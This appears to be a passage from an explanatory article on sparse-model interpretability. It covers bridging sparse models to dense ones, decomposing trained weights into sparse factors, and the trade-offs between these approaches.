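Gao and colleagues connect a sparse model to an existing dense one by training the sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge works like a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations. The encoder maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and the decoder maps them back.

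Besides the usual prediction loss, training uses two kinds of bridge loss. One measures how accurately each bridge translates between the two models. The other compares the dense model's predictions with those of a hybrid network, which starts in one model and crosses a bridge into the other. With eight bridged layers there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to mix the two models, so training uses only the hybrids that cross over once.

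Gao and colleagues then used the sparse model to edit the dense one. They found a channel in the sparse model that encodes the type of quotation mark, calculated how it would change if a double mark were a single one, and used the bridge to apply that change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit had a weaker effect, making the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" more like one beginning with "while", which should end in a colon.

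Both edits used the same four-layer dense model and channels that the researchers picked by hand, and the researchers call the results preliminary. The edits show that the two models represent some of the same information in ways that a bridge can translate, but not that the models compute it by the same steps. A direction that represents "single quotation mark" would work in this test regardless of how the dense model computed it.

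### Rewriting finished weights as sparse ones

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (August 2026) brings sparse connections to existing models without training a new one. It approximates each weight matrix as a product of two matrices that consist largely of zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit, a rank-one subcomponent that reads from only some inputs and writes to only some outputs. The researchers fix the number of nonzero entries and alternately improve A and B so that AB gives nearly the same outputs as W on a small sample of activations.

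The method needed a few thousand tokens to replace one matrix in GPT-2 small with good accuracy, while transcoders and a modified version of VPD needed about a million. On four tasks, circuits made of the new units needed fewer edges to reproduce the model's behaviour. The results were similar for one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B. A version that uses no text stayed closer to the original weights but preserved the model's predictions less well.

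The units are much less sparse than the neurons of Gao and colleagues. One of the GPT-2 tests used roughly 768 units per layer. If A and B together have half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, each of those units has about 1,500 connections on average, compared with 3,840 for a dense rank-one piece of the same matrix.

The researchers also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, keeping about a third as many nonzero weights.

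| Model | Tokens used | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors after fine-tuning | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse model trained from scratch | 2.9 billion | 3.45 |

This saves tokens for anyone who already has a trained model, but the token counts exclude the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Fine-tuning also adjusts the nonzero weights to predict text well rather than to match GPT-2, so the result may drift away from the model it is supposed to explain. Replacing a single matrix avoids this problem because it needs no fine-tuning.

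### Choosing between a sparse model and a decomposition

Training a sparse model makes most sense when researchers want to know how a computation can work and can study any model that performs it. The circuits then consist of the network's own weights, with no separate encoder or importance predictor to explain. Sparse models are also useful for testing other interpretability methods, because researchers know more about what those methods should find. For questions about a particular deployed model, decomposing that model is more direct, and starting with sparse factors takes little compute.

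Sparse models may not work the way dense ones do. If a network with few connections solves a problem differently, even a perfect explanation of it would be of little help in understanding the models people use. Gao and colleagues argue that both kinds of network may learn the same basic circuit patterns, and they offer some early evidence. The tokens that are hard for sparse models are largely the ones that are hard for dense models, with a correlation about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random seeds. The mistake with long nested lists also carried over to dense models.

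The second piece of evidence is stronger because it began as a prediction from a circuit, whereas similar errors on individual tokens could mean that some tokens are hard for any method. The shared mistake might still have other causes in the dense models, where nobody has traced the circuit.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) takes a trained GPT-2 and trains it further to make its attention connections sparse. The circuits before and after overlap by about 40–50%, so some of the original computation stays where it was and some moves elsewhere. This gives a rough idea of how far a sparse model can differ from a dense one. A sparse model trained from scratch is even less likely to match a particular dense model.

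In a post about the work, Gao and colleagues say their main goal is one fully understood model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, from which researchers could learn what patterns to look for in larger models. They also suggest saving compute by training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important set of texts, such as cases of deception or refusal. But narrow data can make cheating easier, as it did when GPT-2 was decomposed on two sentences, so such a model would need especially strict tests against the dense original.
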